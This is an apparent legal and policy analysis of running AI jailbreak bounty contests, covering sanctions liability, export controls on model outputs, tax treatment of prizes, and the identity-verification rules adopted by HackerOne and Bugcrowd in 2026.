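Small payments can lead to a public penalty. In December 2020 BitGo, a US company that provides digital wallets, agreed to pay $98,830 because of 183 transactions, worth about $9,100 in total, by customers who had logged in from Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. BitGo recorded these customers' IP addresses for security but had not used them to check for sanctions. Contest platforms often keep similar records to catch people with several accounts, so OFAC could make the same complaint against those platforms.

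### The nearest guidance on paying an unknown party

OFAC appears to have published nothing about AI bounties. Its closest guidance concerns ransomware, where victims also pay people they know only by a handle. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) warns victims, and the companies that pay on their behalf, that they face strict liability, which applies even if they didn't know the recipient was sanctioned. The advisory names several ransomware operators that OFAC has sanctioned, including North Korea's Lazarus Group and Russia's Evil Corp, so an unidentified recipient could well be one of them.

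A sponsor has a weaker excuse than a ransomware victim for not knowing whom it is paying, because it sets its own timetable and can withhold payment until the winner gives a name. A hospital with locked computers may have only hours to decide, and the criminals will not identify themselves. Because ransoms reward crime, OFAC presumes that it will deny applications for a licence to pay them. That presumption does not apply to bounties, so a sponsor that wants to pay a particular researcher in an embargoed country has some chance of getting a licence.

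The advisory also lists what makes OFAC lenient: a sanctions compliance programme suited to the company's risks, a prompt and complete report to the authorities, and continued cooperation. A company that has done these things is more likely to receive a private letter than a public fine. The advisory has no legal force of its own. It does not cover the work of researchers who gather intelligence on cyber threats, and refers readers to separate Justice Department guidance on that work.

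Paying in cryptocurrency changes none of these duties. OFAC's guidance for the virtual-currency industry applies the same rules to cryptocurrency as to dollars, and recommends controls that fit a company's risks, regular testing, and staff training. An open contest that pays strangers in many countries is fairly high-risk by that standard, even though the sums are small.

### How European and British rules differ

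EU sanctions regulations are more lenient toward honest mistakes, since a person is generally not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. This helps a sponsor that checked the recipient's identity and was deceived by a convincing fake more than one that never asked for a name. A 2024 directive requires member states to treat deliberate breaches as crimes, but lets them exempt dealings worth less than €10,000. A single $5,000 prize would fall below that limit, though a series of linked payments might not.

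British law, like American law, allows civil fines for sanctions breaches without proof that a person knew or suspected they were committing one. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, has had this power since June 2022. In 2025 it consulted on raising the maximum fine from the greater of £1 million or half the value of the breach to the greater of £2 million or the full value. Criminal liability still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect.

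The US, the EU and the UK also test companies differently. In the EU and the UK, sanctions can cover a company because a listed person controls it, even if that person owns only a small stake. A sponsor operating in all three places therefore can't rely on the American ownership test alone.

Neither the EU nor the UK embargoes Cuba, and an EU regulation prohibits European companies from complying with certain American laws on trade with Cuba. A US sponsor has to exclude Cuban residents, but a European platform that excluded them only because of US law could violate that regulation. The sponsor and the platform should resolve this conflict before the platform adds an American country list to its terms.

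### When a report is free, commissioned or paid for

US sanctions law has an exemption for informational materials that could cover jailbreak reports. In 1988, after the government had confiscated publications from embargoed countries, Congress barred sanctions from restricting the import or export of such materials. In 1994 it extended the protection to information in any format. The exemption also covers commercial dealings, so an American may buy a finished book from a seller in Tehran.

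OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Under the Iran regulations, it does not cover material "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", advance payments for most unfinished work, or help with creating or substantially altering material. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld this reading in a case about chemical-industry software that a seller had adapted for Iranian customers. The court distinguished standard products in wide circulation from products made for a particular buyer.

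Suppose a researcher in Iran finds a jailbreak on their own initiative and emails a report to a US developer without asking for anything. Receiving the report is probably exempt because it existed before the developer had any contact with the researcher. The exemption is less likely to apply if the developer asks for more tests or helps rewrite the report, because it is then taking part in new work.

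Commissioning a report is riskier, even without payment. A contest sponsor tells participants which model to attack, which questions to get answered and how to present the evidence, so each submission is work made to order. The Iran regulations prohibit importing Iranian services, and that may include unpaid work. In *United States v. Banki* (2012), another appeals court held that a person can provide a "service" to Iran without charging for it. The purpose of isolating Iran seems to apply to free work received from Iran too, though a sponsor could argue that receiving free work is different from providing it.

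Payment makes the sponsor's position even more difficult, although a sponsor that pays for a report written before the bounty existed has a fair claim to the exemption. For an ordinary bounty, the sponsor could argue that no transaction happens until it accepts a completed report. OFAC could answer that the offer of $5,000 prompted the participant to write the report. No court appears to have decided this point, so a sponsor would be unwise to rely on that argument.

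The case of Virgil Griffith, an American who worked for the Ethereum Foundation, suggests how far prosecutors may go. In 2019 he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea after the State Department had refused him permission to travel. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea. Griffith replied that nobody there had paid him and that he had presented only general information available through a Google search. Prosecutors said that he drew diagrams on a whiteboard and answered questions. Judge Castel (2021), in *Opinion and Order*, refused to dismiss the charge. He followed *Banki* on whether a service requires a fee, accepted OFAC's reading of the exemption, and left it to a jury to decide what Griffith had said.

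Griffith pleaded guilty, so the case never went to a jury. A judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced*. He had written to a colleague that his plans would help North Korea get around sanctions, so his case is of little help in assessing the risk to a sponsor that doesn't know where a participant lives. But it shows that explaining public information to a particular audience can put someone at risk of prosecution.

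Some lawyers think the government's reading is wrong. Just Security's *Recent North Korea Sanctions Arrest Raises Questions About Free Speech Rights* argues that Griffith's talk would probably have had legal protection if prosecutors had described it as a transfer of information rather than a service. Courts may become more open to this argument. Judge Castel and the *Amirnazmi* court both deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the statute, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Court added that this change did not by itself overturn earlier rulings.

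OFAC licenses some commissioned writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* lets Americans commission books, journals and newspapers from Iran and pay in advance, as long as the Iranian government is not involved. Academic and research institutions don't count as the government for this purpose. But a jailbreak report that only the sponsor will read is not a publication. The licence also excludes customised services, software development and work on export-controlled technology, so malware and weapons tasks are especially unlikely to qualify.

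### What platforms do in practice

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, HackerOne stopped paying researchers in Russia and Belarus, and researchers in Ukraine found they couldn't withdraw their earnings either. One of them, Vladimir Metnëw, published emails in which the company attributed the block to economic sanctions against his region, although the United States had not embargoed Ukraine as a whole. He regained access within days, according to The Daily Swig's *HackerOne lifts 'sanctions' against Ukrainian hackers*.

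HackerOne's chief executive made matters worse by tweeting that the company would give the earnings of researchers in sanctioned countries to charity. He soon withdrew the statement and said HackerOne donates rewards only when the researcher asks it to. In its *Sanctions FAQ*, HackerOne apologised for its communication and blamed the delays in paying Ukrainians on payment channels and stricter screening. It also said 15 Ukrainians who had already passed its background checks had received a badly worded message about further screening. Payments to Russia and Belarus remained on hold, and HackerOne kept the money in separate accounts until it could legally release it.

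Sanctions probably did not require such a broad hold. The United States had listed many Russian banks, companies and officials, but it had not embargoed Russia or Belarus. The Stack asked several platforms which legal provision prevented them from paying, and none had answered by the time it published. Intigriti, a Belgian platform, said it was holding payments because neither bank transfers nor PayPal could reliably reach the researchers, and it promised to reserve unpaid bounties for at least two years. This explanation was more candid. A sponsor may also find that no bank will carry a lawful payment.

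HackerOne continued to accept vulnerability reports from the affected regions without paying for them. This protects users, but according to The Stack, critics objected that unpaid researchers could sell their findings to criminal gangs instead. Accepting free reports from an embargoed territory would also raise the legal problem of commissioned work.

AI bounty programs usually handle sanctions with a line in their terms. The table compares the lists from Gray Swan (June 2025) and 0DIN (terms last updated 2 October 2026) with US law.

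| Territory | US position | Gray Swan | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Embargo | Barred | Barred |
| Crimea | Embargo | Not named | Barred |
| Occupied Donetsk and Luhansk | Embargo since February 2022 | Not named | Not named |
| Russia | Many listed persons and some banned services, but no general embargo | Barred | Not named |
| Syria | Embargo ended on 30 June 2025, though some people remain listed | Barred | Barred |
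| Sudan | Embargo ended in October 2017, though some people remain listed | Not named | Barred |

Both lists are partly outdated. Gray Swan's entry for Syria was correct in early June 2025, but President Trump ended the Syria programme at the end of that month. 0DIN still named Syria more than a year later, and still named Sudan nine years after the embargo on it ended. The remaining Sudan programme targets people whom the US government blames for destabilising the country. Residents of Sudan and Syria who aren't themselves on a sanctions list may therefore usually be paid, although 0DIN's terms describe both countries as being on one.

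The omissions are more dangerous for a sponsor. A resident of occupied Donetsk who considers it part of Ukraine could enter Gray Swan's contest without breaking the country rule, but the sponsor would still be liable. 0DIN lists its countries as examples, so its wording could cover Donetsk, but a participant would have to know that.

A company may exclude more countries than the law requires, and banks may give it reason to. But unnecessary exclusions keep out researchers who could have reported flaws, and may encourage some to lie about where they live. A rule that names no countries goes out of date less easily. The rules for Trend Micro's October 2026 hacking contest in Ireland exclude residents of any "embargoed or sanctioned country" and anyone on a US denied-persons list. Entrants may find this hard to apply to a country like Russia, which is heavily sanctioned but not embargoed. The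 Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* bar awards to teams on US terrorist lists or under sanctions, also without naming a country.

Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety also make winners responsible for checking that they may legally accept a prize. That may settle a dispute with a winner, but the sponsor remains liable to OFAC. A workable rule would name the currently embargoed territories, say that the list can change, and give the date it was last checked.

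### Why a self-declared country is weak evidence

Participants who select their country from a menu can lie about it. On 12 March 2026, OFAC sanctioned six people and two companies for helping North Koreans get remote technology jobs under false identities. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* estimates that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, and says that the North Korean government takes most of the workers' wages. These sanctions followed three similar actions in July and August 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

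Even a truthful answer about location could mislead a sponsor. One of those sanctioned, Yun Song Guk, led a group of North Koreans who did freelance work from Boten, Laos. He could have truthfully selected "Laos" as his location, and an internet address there would have confirmed it. One man outside the group worked with him on freelance contracts, and another handled several dozen transactions with him worth more than $70,000 in total, so the average payment was within the range of an ordinary bounty.

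The account that receives a prize may also be in someone else's name. OFAC says that one of the Vietnamese men it sanctioned acted as a proxy for a North Korean procurement agent and probably let the agent use his name to open bank accounts. A sponsor that matched the winner's name to such an account would find nothing wrong. A search of the SDN List would also miss a proxy whom OFAC has not yet listed.

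Bounties suit this kind of fraud because participants work remotely, need no interview and can be known only by a username until they win. The Treasury's announcement suggests that asking participants to select their country from a menu would not keep North Koreans out. But the announcement concerns jobs and freelance contracts, so it isn't evidence that North Koreans have won AI contests.

Self-declaration still has some use. It turns away honest people who are ineligible, and a false answer gives the sponsor grounds to withhold a prize. It may also count slightly in the sponsor's favour with OFAC, if the sponsor does not ignore evidence that contradicts the declaration. If a participant selects Portugal but always logs in from Iran, the sponsor has the same problem BitGo had. Identity documents are stronger evidence than a country chosen from a menu, though the North Korean schemes use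 stolen and forged ones.

### When an answer on a screen is an export

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover most civilian technology that also has military uses. Sending controlled technical information to someone abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting someone read the information on a screen can count as releasing it.

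Citizenship matters for export controls even where it doesn't matter for sanctions. An Iranian engineer who lives in Boston on a temporary visa can usually accept a prize under the Iran sanctions. But if she sees controlled technology during the contest, the developer may need a licence, as though it had sent the information to Iran. This rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or recognised refugees, because they don't count as foreign persons.

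Only some technical information needs an export licence, depending partly on its destination. The Commerce Department's control list covers technology for producing certain toxins, pathogens and chemical precursors, as well as technology for some hacking tools. The State Department separately regulates military technology, including chemical warfare agents, and the Energy Department controls nuclear technology. In general, the Commerce controls cover only the details that make a controlled result possible.

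The Commerce rules don't cover published information, which is information the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. A passage from a published chemistry textbook remains uncontrolled even if someone uses a jailbreak to make a model repeat it. The rules also exclude basic and applied research if the researchers intend to publish the results and are free to do so.

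The rules are much less clear when a model writes something new. It might combine details from twenty papers into a working procedure that no single paper contains, or fill in a step that specialists have deliberately left out. The result may not be public even though each source is. The exclusion depends on whether the information itself is available to the public, and nothing in the rules exempts information because a machine wrote it. So a model's answer can probably be controlled technology if it is accurate, unpublished and specific enough.

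There are good arguments on the other side. Many answers are wrong, and a recipe that does not work is hardly the information someone needs to make the product. Developers can also argue that their training text was mostly public, so a capable reader could have reached the same answer. No court appears to have ruled on either argument. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend two models settled neither, because it restricted who could use the models and did not classify particular answers.

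It is also uncertain who the exporter would be. In a 2009 opinion, the Commerce Department said that a company renting out computing power is not normally the exporter of technology that its customers create with it. A model developer could rely on this opinion by analogy, but the analogy seems weak because the developer's own system generates the answer and a bounty sponsor has asked for it.

A non-disclosure agreement, like the one in OpenAI's biology bounty, can make the sponsor's position worse, because research that nobody may publish does not fit the research exclusion. The sponsor can avoid releasing technology to participants by choosing questions whose answers are already public, or by withholding the answers from them. It can't solve the problem by publishing a dangerous answer.

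Export controls on malware have a partial exception. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's rules on technology for intrusion software have not applied to information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analyzing it with them. The exception may cover a participant who sends attack code to a developer to show how a product is vulnerable. It is harder to apply when a model has written malware that targets another company's product, because the developer is fixing its own safeguards and not the flaw that the malware exploits.

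The sanctions exemption for information would not protect a sponsor that exported controlled technology. Under the Iran regulations, the exemption does not cover exports of items that the United States controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. A sponsor might therefore lawfully receive a finished report from someone in Tehran but not send that person a controlled answer to check. Violations of the Commerce rules carry separate civil penalties of up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. As with sanctions, the government can impose these penalties without proving that the exporter knew of the violation.

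European and British controls also cover technical information sent abroad electronically, but they exempt information in the public domain. They have no general equivalent of the deemed export, so showing controlled information to a foreign citizen inside Germany is usually not an export, though sending it to that person in another country may be.

Contest terms seldom address export controls. Trend Micro warns contestants that export rules may apply to the software and technology they bring to its event, and makes them responsible for compliance. 0DIN's terms and Gray Swan's general terms do not mention export controls. The sponsor of the example programme can't classify each answer before a participant sees it, so it should have a specialist classify the listed weapons questions before the contest opens.

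### After a sanctions match

Suppose one of the 12 winners submits a passport with a name resembling one on the SDN List. The platform should stop the payment, suspend the account and keep all records. It should then compare the winner's date of birth, nationality and address with the entry, since many people share a name with someone on the list. If the details clearly differ, the platform can record its reasons and pay. It can ask OFAC about a close case.

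If the match is real, the sponsor or platform must block the prize and can't cancel it and keep the money. OFAC defines property broadly enough to include future and contingent interests, so a prize that someone has won but not received probably counts. Under the Iran regulations, for example, the holder must put blocked funds in an interest-bearing US account that the owner can't access. The holder doesn't have to convert blocked cryptocurrency into dollars. The winner can't redirect the money to a teammate or a charity, because that would also be dealing in blocked property.

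If a winner lives in an embargoed territory but isn't blocked, as is the case for ordinary residents of Iran, the sponsor should reject the payment and keep its money. The Cuba rules block most Cuban residents, so the sponsor should block their prizes instead. Sponsors should take legal advice on this step, because paying, returning or keeping the money can each be wrong under some sanctions programmes.

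The sponsor must report to OFAC within 10 business days of blocking property or rejecting a transaction. Anyone holding blocked property on 30 June must also file an annual report by 30 September. The penalty for a late report can be $3,642 if it is filed within 30 days of the deadline and $7,289 if it is filed later. If the report concerns blocked assets, the penalty can rise by $1,459 for each additional 30 days. The sponsor must keep its records for 10 years, up from five before March 2025.

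If the sponsor has already paid, it should stop any further payments, find out whether the same person won under other usernames, and consider disclosing the violation to OFAC. In an ordinary case, disclosure would cut the starting penalty for one $5,000 prize from $10,000 to $2,500. The sponsor has to act quickly, because it generally loses this reduction if OFAC finds out first or if a bank blocks the transfer and files the legally required report. Disclosure also invites questions about every other payment the programme has made, so the sponsor should have a lawyer review those payments before it files a full account.

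## Checking identity before submission or payment

Sanctions law gives a sponsor a strong reason to learn a winner's name before it sends money. People in the bounty business often call this identity check "know your customer" (KYC), a banking term. It can mean the duties of banks and money transmitters, the paperwork that tax authorities expect from anyone who pays people, or checks that a platform chooses to make. An ordinary US sponsor must do the tax paperwork. Banking law rarely binds it directly, and it accepts a platform's own checks when it signs up.

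### Who has a legal duty to check

US banks must collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Money transmitters, which take money from one person and send it to another, must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and run an anti-money-laundering programme. A company that pays prizes from its own account is neither, and no US banking rule requires it to verify a winner's identity. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, does not require an identity check either, but strict liability for sanctions violations makes it risky to pay without one.

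A platform's position is less clear, because it takes the sponsor's money and passes it on to participants. FinCEN exempts businesses that move money only as an integral part of another service, but it decides case by case, and US states have their own licensing rules. Many platforms leave the transfer to a regulated company. Huntr, Palo Alto Networks' bounty programme for AI security flaws, pays through Stripe. Its *Participation Terms* require first-time winners to open a Stripe account and give Stripe whatever it asks for to verify their identity.

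Some platforms say that anti-money-laundering law applies to them directly. HackenProof's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) cite such duties as a reason to request documents before admitting anyone to a private programme. HackenProof operates from Estonia and keeps users' balances, including any money they deposit, in USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar. Holding users' money makes it look more like a financial business than a sponsor paying 12 prizes does.

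European platforms may also have to identify participants for tax purposes. Since 2023 an EU directive, DAC7, has required digital platforms to report the names, addresses and tax numbers of people who sell personal services through them. It may cover bounty platforms, since it applies to task-based work done at a user's request.

### Whether a bounty is a prize or pay for services

In the United States, a business that pays someone at least $2,000 in a year for services, or as a prize, must normally report the payment to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The threshold was $600 until the end of 2025. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC*, the payer must also withhold tax if the person has not supplied a taxpayer number. This "backup withholding" is 24% of the payment, or $1,200 of a $5,000 bounty.

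Winners identify themselves on a signed tax form and do not have to supply a photo of their passport. An American winner fills in Form W-9, while a foreign individual usually gives a name, citizenship and address on Form W-8BEN. Both sign under penalty of perjury, and the payer can generally rely on the form unless it has reason to doubt the information. A winner could therefore easily give a false name, but would take a serious risk by doing so.

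If a platform pays on the sponsor's behalf, the platform may have to report the payment. The IRS looks at whether it manages or oversees the payment, or has a significant financial interest in it. A platform that judges the entries and picks the winners probably meets that test. The sponsor and platform should agree in writing who will file, because each might otherwise assume the other is doing it.

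US tax law distinguishes a prize from pay for services. For American winners, this mostly affects which form the payer uses, though pay for services can also be subject to self-employment tax. The distinction matters much more for winners abroad. Under the IRS's *Special Rules for Determining Sources of Scholarships and Fellowship Grants* (1995), which also cover prizes, a prize from a US company is US income wherever the winner lives, while pay for services is US income only if the person did the work in the US.

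Pay and prizes from US sources are normally subject to withholding when they go to a foreigner who doesn't live in the US. The IRS's *Federal income tax withholding and reporting* gives a rate of 30% for pay, or less where a tax treaty allows, and the same general rate applies to prizes. The table applies to foreign winners who have filled in the right form.

| Winner of $5,000 | If the money is pay for services | If the money is a prize |
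|---|---|---|
| American who gives a taxpayer number | Nothing withheld | Nothing withheld |
| American who gives no number | $1,200 withheld | $1,200 withheld |
| Foreigner who lives and works abroad | Nothing withheld | $1,500 withheld, or less under a treaty |

Suppose ten of the 12 winners in the example programme live and work abroad. The sponsor would have to withhold up to $15,000 in tax if the bounties are prizes, but nothing if they are pay. A US payer that fails to withhold required tax can owe it itself, so a sponsor that wrongly treats the bounties as pay could owe up to $15,000 after already paying the winners in full.

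The IRS appears to have published nothing on whether a bounty is a prize or payment for services. A bounty looks like a prize because participants have no duty to do anything and most receive nothing. But the sponsor specifies the work, uses the results and often takes rights over them, which looks more like buying a service. The IRS treats an award for services as pay, and gives the example of a bonus for the top commission salesperson.

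Calling the money a prize in the terms probably won't settle how it is taxed. Huntr says it pays only prizes and contributors are neither employees nor contractors, although a later clause calls both sides independent contractors. It also takes ownership of each contribution and forbids contributors to show it to anyone else. An adviser could argue from terms like these that the money is a prize or that it is payment for work, so a sponsor should get tax advice before it announces the amounts.

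A narrow exception treats some awards to foreigners as foreign income if they come from US charities or public bodies and are for past work in the public interest. Awards from a non-profit that runs a safety contest might qualify, but awards from a commercial developer would not.

A sponsor that has only a winner's username cannot tell where the winner did the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amounts subject to withholding*, income counts as coming from the United States if the payer can't determine its source at the time of payment. Paying a winner without asking where they worked therefore tends to increase the tax that the sponsor must withhold.

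### What changes with cryptocurrency

Most of the sponsor's duties stay the same if it pays in cryptocurrency. FinCEN does not treat a company as a money transmitter merely because it pays its own debts in virtual currency, but a platform that accepts tokens from a sponsor and forwards them is more likely to be treated as one. For tax purposes, the sponsor reports the tokens' dollar value on the day of payment. Withholding still applies, so the sponsor needs to hold back the tax before sending the winner the rest.

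The main difference between a bank transfer and a cryptocurrency payment is that a bank has identified the holder of the receiving account, whereas a private cryptocurrency wallet is only a string of characters. Some platforms therefore do their own identity checks. According to its *Payment Preferences*, HackerOne pays Bitcoin and USDC directly to participants' wallets, but only after they pass its identity check. Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in blockchain software, can pay in ordinary money or cryptocurrency, and its *Terms of Service* (2025) require identity and tax checks for both.

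HackenProof has more discretion, because its terms allow it to check identities but don't require it to do so before every payment. Participants don't have to register under their real names, and they receive rewards in USDC. A US sponsor that uses a platform with terms like these should have the platform agree by contract to check every winner's identity.

European rules make cryptocurrency less anonymous when a regulated company handles it. Since the end of 2024, crypto companies in the EU have had to collect information on the sender and recipient of transfers of any size. A European exchange therefore knows the identity of any winner who keeps a wallet there.

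Cryptocurrency can also give participants less privacy than they expect. Most blockchains are public, so anyone who connects a username to a wallet can see the wallet's other payments, possibly for years. A bank transfer reveals the winner's name to the banks involved, but not to the public. Sponsors also usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment sent to the wrong person.

### The 2026 move to checks before submission

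Under HackerOne's earlier payment rules, researchers could verify their identity once they had submitted a report or received a reward. During 2026, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the two best-known US bounty platforms, moved the identity check to before researchers submit a report.

They did so because of a flood of bad reports, many produced with AI. In March, Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It blamed novices who submitted AI output without checking it, automated systems that sent reports in bulk, and security firms that seemed to be using its reviewers' verdicts to train AI. Some of those firms sent reports from several accounts. At first, Bugcrowd required identity verification only from accounts with at least ten invalid reports and from banned users who appealed.

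In May Bugcrowd extended the requirement to everyone who submits to its managed paid programmes, public or private. It said that people were evading its penalties by opening new accounts, and that every submission should be traceable to a responsible individual. It also limited how many reports a poorly performing account could have under review at once. Vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports of flaws but don't pay for them, stayed open to unverified people.

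HackerOne introduced a similar rule in August. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, the company wanted to reduce low-quality submissions, review valid reports faster, and tie researchers' reputations to their verified identities. The outlet first attributed the rule to payment regulations, but corrected this because HackerOne already had a separate identity check for payments. Unpaid programmes stayed open there too.

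The two companies justified the checks by citing workload, duplicate accounts and reputation. Neither presented them as protection against weapons information or other dangerous AI outputs, and the checks are not well designed for that purpose.

HackerOne's *ID Verification* requires researchers to be at least 18 and to photograph an original passport, identity card, residence permit or driving licence. The company rejects scans and photocopies. Its contractor, Veriff, may also ask for a selfie with the document. Researchers can't use a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address), a private browsing window, or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. A decision can take up to 72 hours. Verification lasts 12 months, and anyone who lets it lapse can no longer submit to paid programmes.

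Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* describes a similar check through another contractor, Jumio. Researchers submit an identity document and take a live photo of their face. They have five attempts before they must ask for help. The system blocks a document already linked to another Bugcrowd account, even a banned one. Bugcrowd says most people will need to pass only once, and anyone it had already verified for payment does not have to repeat the check.

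These rules shut out some people who have done nothing wrong. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, which could affect refugees and others with unusual papers. It tells under-18s to ask about alternatives, although minors are still welcome under its disclosure standards, updated in July, and can claim bounties through a parent. Bugcrowd warns that someone who looks much older than their document photo may fail the check. A person who depends on a VPN for safety has to turn it off or give up the paid programmes.

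A verified researcher can still be pseudonymous to the sponsor, who doesn't receive the researcher's passport and may never learn their name. HackerOne says that sponsors' staff can't see, review or waive anyone's verification status. Sponsors can still infer it, because verified researchers display a green badge on their profiles and nobody else can submit to a paid programme. Only verified researchers can claim a HackerOne alias address, so passing the check can make them more anonymous to the sponsor.

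### When to check

A platform could check identity at registration, before giving access to hazardous tasks, at submission, or at payment. Suppose 120 of the 400 registrants in the example programme ask to try the weapons task, 40 get a dangerous answer, 30 of those submit it, and 12 win.

| When the platform checks | People it checks | What they may already have |
|---|---|---|
| At registration | 400 | Nothing |
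| Before hazardous tasks | 120 | Results of harmless tasks |
| At submission | 30 | A dangerous answer |
| At payout | 12 | A dangerous answer, which the sponsor has now seen |

The price of identity checks hardly matters in deciding when to run them. At a hypothetical $3 each, checking all 400 people before submission would cost $1,200 and checking only the 12 winners before payment would cost $36, a small difference in a contest with $60,000 in prizes. But early checks require the platform to store hundreds of documents from people who may never send a prompt. They also drive away people who are only curious, some of whom could turn out to be very good at eliciting dangerous outputs.

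Checking identity at payout works for sanctions and tax rules, which mainly concern the person being paid. It doesn't stop anonymous people from obtaining dangerous outputs, because the winner already has one by then and the 28 others who got one in this example are never checked. Checking at submission is only slightly better, because someone who wants a dangerous output for their own use can keep it and submit nothing.

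The Bugcrowd and HackerOne rules work for software flaws but are weaker when sponsors apply them to AI outputs. The platforms wanted to protect their reviewers from bad reports, so checking identity before the report is submitted is enough. A sponsor worried about weapons information needs to check identity before giving someone access to the model or the task. If the model is already public, the sponsor can't check people before they use it, but it can still restrict who sees its questions and receives its grader's verdicts.

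Late checks can also be unfair to participants. Someone may spend weeks on a contest, submit a good jailbreak and only then discover that their identity card isn't acceptable. Code4rena cancels an award if the winner doesn't complete the checks within 30 days of the announcement. Huntr gives participants 12 months to provide valid payment details. HackerOne reviews rewards that have gone unpaid for nine months and may return the money to the sponsor. In each case the sponsor may already have the finding. A sponsor that prefers a late check should list the acceptable documents and countries before anyone starts work.

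Identity checks can easily miss members of a team. Huntr pays the person who submits and leaves that person to share the money, so it may never identify the collaborators. Code4rena requires every contributor to register, which is better for a weapons contest because each team member may have read the model's answer.

### Why a name says little about intent

An identity check confirms that a person is who they claim to be, while a background check looks for past behaviour that might predict trouble. HackerOne requires members of its Clear programme to verify their identity, pass a criminal background check, meet minimum reputation scores and have earned at least $15,000 in bounties.

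Background checks work badly when very few people have bad intentions. As an invented example, suppose that 2 of 400 registrants mean harm and that the check flags 20% of such people, since many of them have no criminal record. It also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, for instance because they share a name with a convicted person or have an old and irrelevant conviction.

| | Mean harm | Do not | Total |
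|---|---|---|---|
| Registrants | 2 | 398 | 400 |
| Flagged | 0.4 | 7.96 | 8.36 |
| Not flagged | 1.6 | 390.04 | 391.64 |

The check flags about eight people. The chance that any one of them means harm is

(2 × 0.20) ÷ (2 × 0.20 + 398 × 0.02) = 0.4 ÷ 8.36 ≈ 4.8%

Fewer than 1 in 20 of the people the check flags are ill-intentioned. A clean result is even less informative, since it lowers the chance that a registrant means harm only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 245. If two registrants are ill-intentioned and their results are independent, the check misses both 64% of the time.

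Improving the check helps less than a sponsor might hope. If it caught 80% of ill-intentioned people, about 1 in 6 of those flagged would mean harm. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 1 in 3, but the check would still miss most ill-intentioned people. A flag therefore justifies human review but is a poor reason for an automatic ban.

Laws on background checks also differ between countries. The GDPR allows private companies to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, so a sponsor can't simply run the same check on participants from all 30 countries. US federal law gives people rights when a company buys a background report to decide whether to employ them, but it is unclear how far those rights extend to contest entrants.

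An identity check may do more good by deterring ill-intentioned people than by flagging them. If one of the two ill-intentioned registrants leaves rather than show a passport, that removes more people than the 0.4 the background check would flag on average. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Objections to checking identity

The most practical objection to checking identity is that identity documents leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a support contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos. A leak from a contest that tests AI models for weapons information could be worse, because it could link entrants' names to attempts to get chemical-weapons answers, and strangers or employers might not believe that the attempts were a legitimate test.

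A platform can reduce the damage by leaving the documents with a verification company, keeping only the result and deleting images soon afterwards. The sponsor must keep sanctions records for ten years, but that rule does not justify keeping passport photos of 388 people it never paid. The GDPR gives face scans special protection when a company uses them to identify someone, and Illinois requires written consent before a company collects them.

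Some participants also have reason to fear their own government. Since 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from giving undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Whether this covers jailbreaks is unclear, but a Chinese researcher who reports to a foreign platform would be taking a risk, and a passport on file would make them easier to identify. HackerOne's ban on VPNs adds to the danger, since without one an internet provider can usually see which sites a customer visits. Even a platform that promised to resist foreign requests for records would have to obey a valid order from a court in its own country, and hackers could steal the records.

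Critics can add that the people a sponsor most wants to exclude can pay someone else to pass the check with a genuine passport and a matching face, then hand over the account. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who uses a third party to verify, but it can only ban those it detects.

This objection is stronger for weapons contests than for ordinary bug bounties. Bugcrowd's rule should work reasonably well for its stated purpose, because flooding a platform from 50 accounts takes 50 documents and 50 people willing to show their faces, which is expensive. But someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only one account. The check will stop people who are careless or have little money. A determined group will treat it as a small expense, though, and an honest researcher who values privacy may leave.

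Identity checks are still useful despite these objections, because a sponsor has to know whom it is paying. But the objections suggest that sponsors should ask for documents only from people who want money or access to something hazardous.

### Ways to learn less about participants

An intermediary can hold the names and give the sponsor only usernames, as HackerOne does. This protects participants from the sponsor but gathers all the names in one place. The sponsor also has to rely on the intermediary's screening, and remains liable if the intermediary misses a sanctions match. The contract between them should state when the intermediary will reveal a name, for example after a court order or a credible threat of violence. A lawyer could act as the intermediary, though US courts don't usually treat a client's identity as confidential.

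Privacy-preserving credentials let someone prove a fact about themselves without giving a name. A government or verification company checks the person's documents and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a contest requires proof of age, the phone sends only a statement that the holder is over 18 and proof that a trusted issuer vouches for it. The phone can also generate a code that stays the same within one contest but differs in every other. The platform can then detect a second account without learning whose it is, and two platforms can't identify shared participants by comparing their lists of codes.

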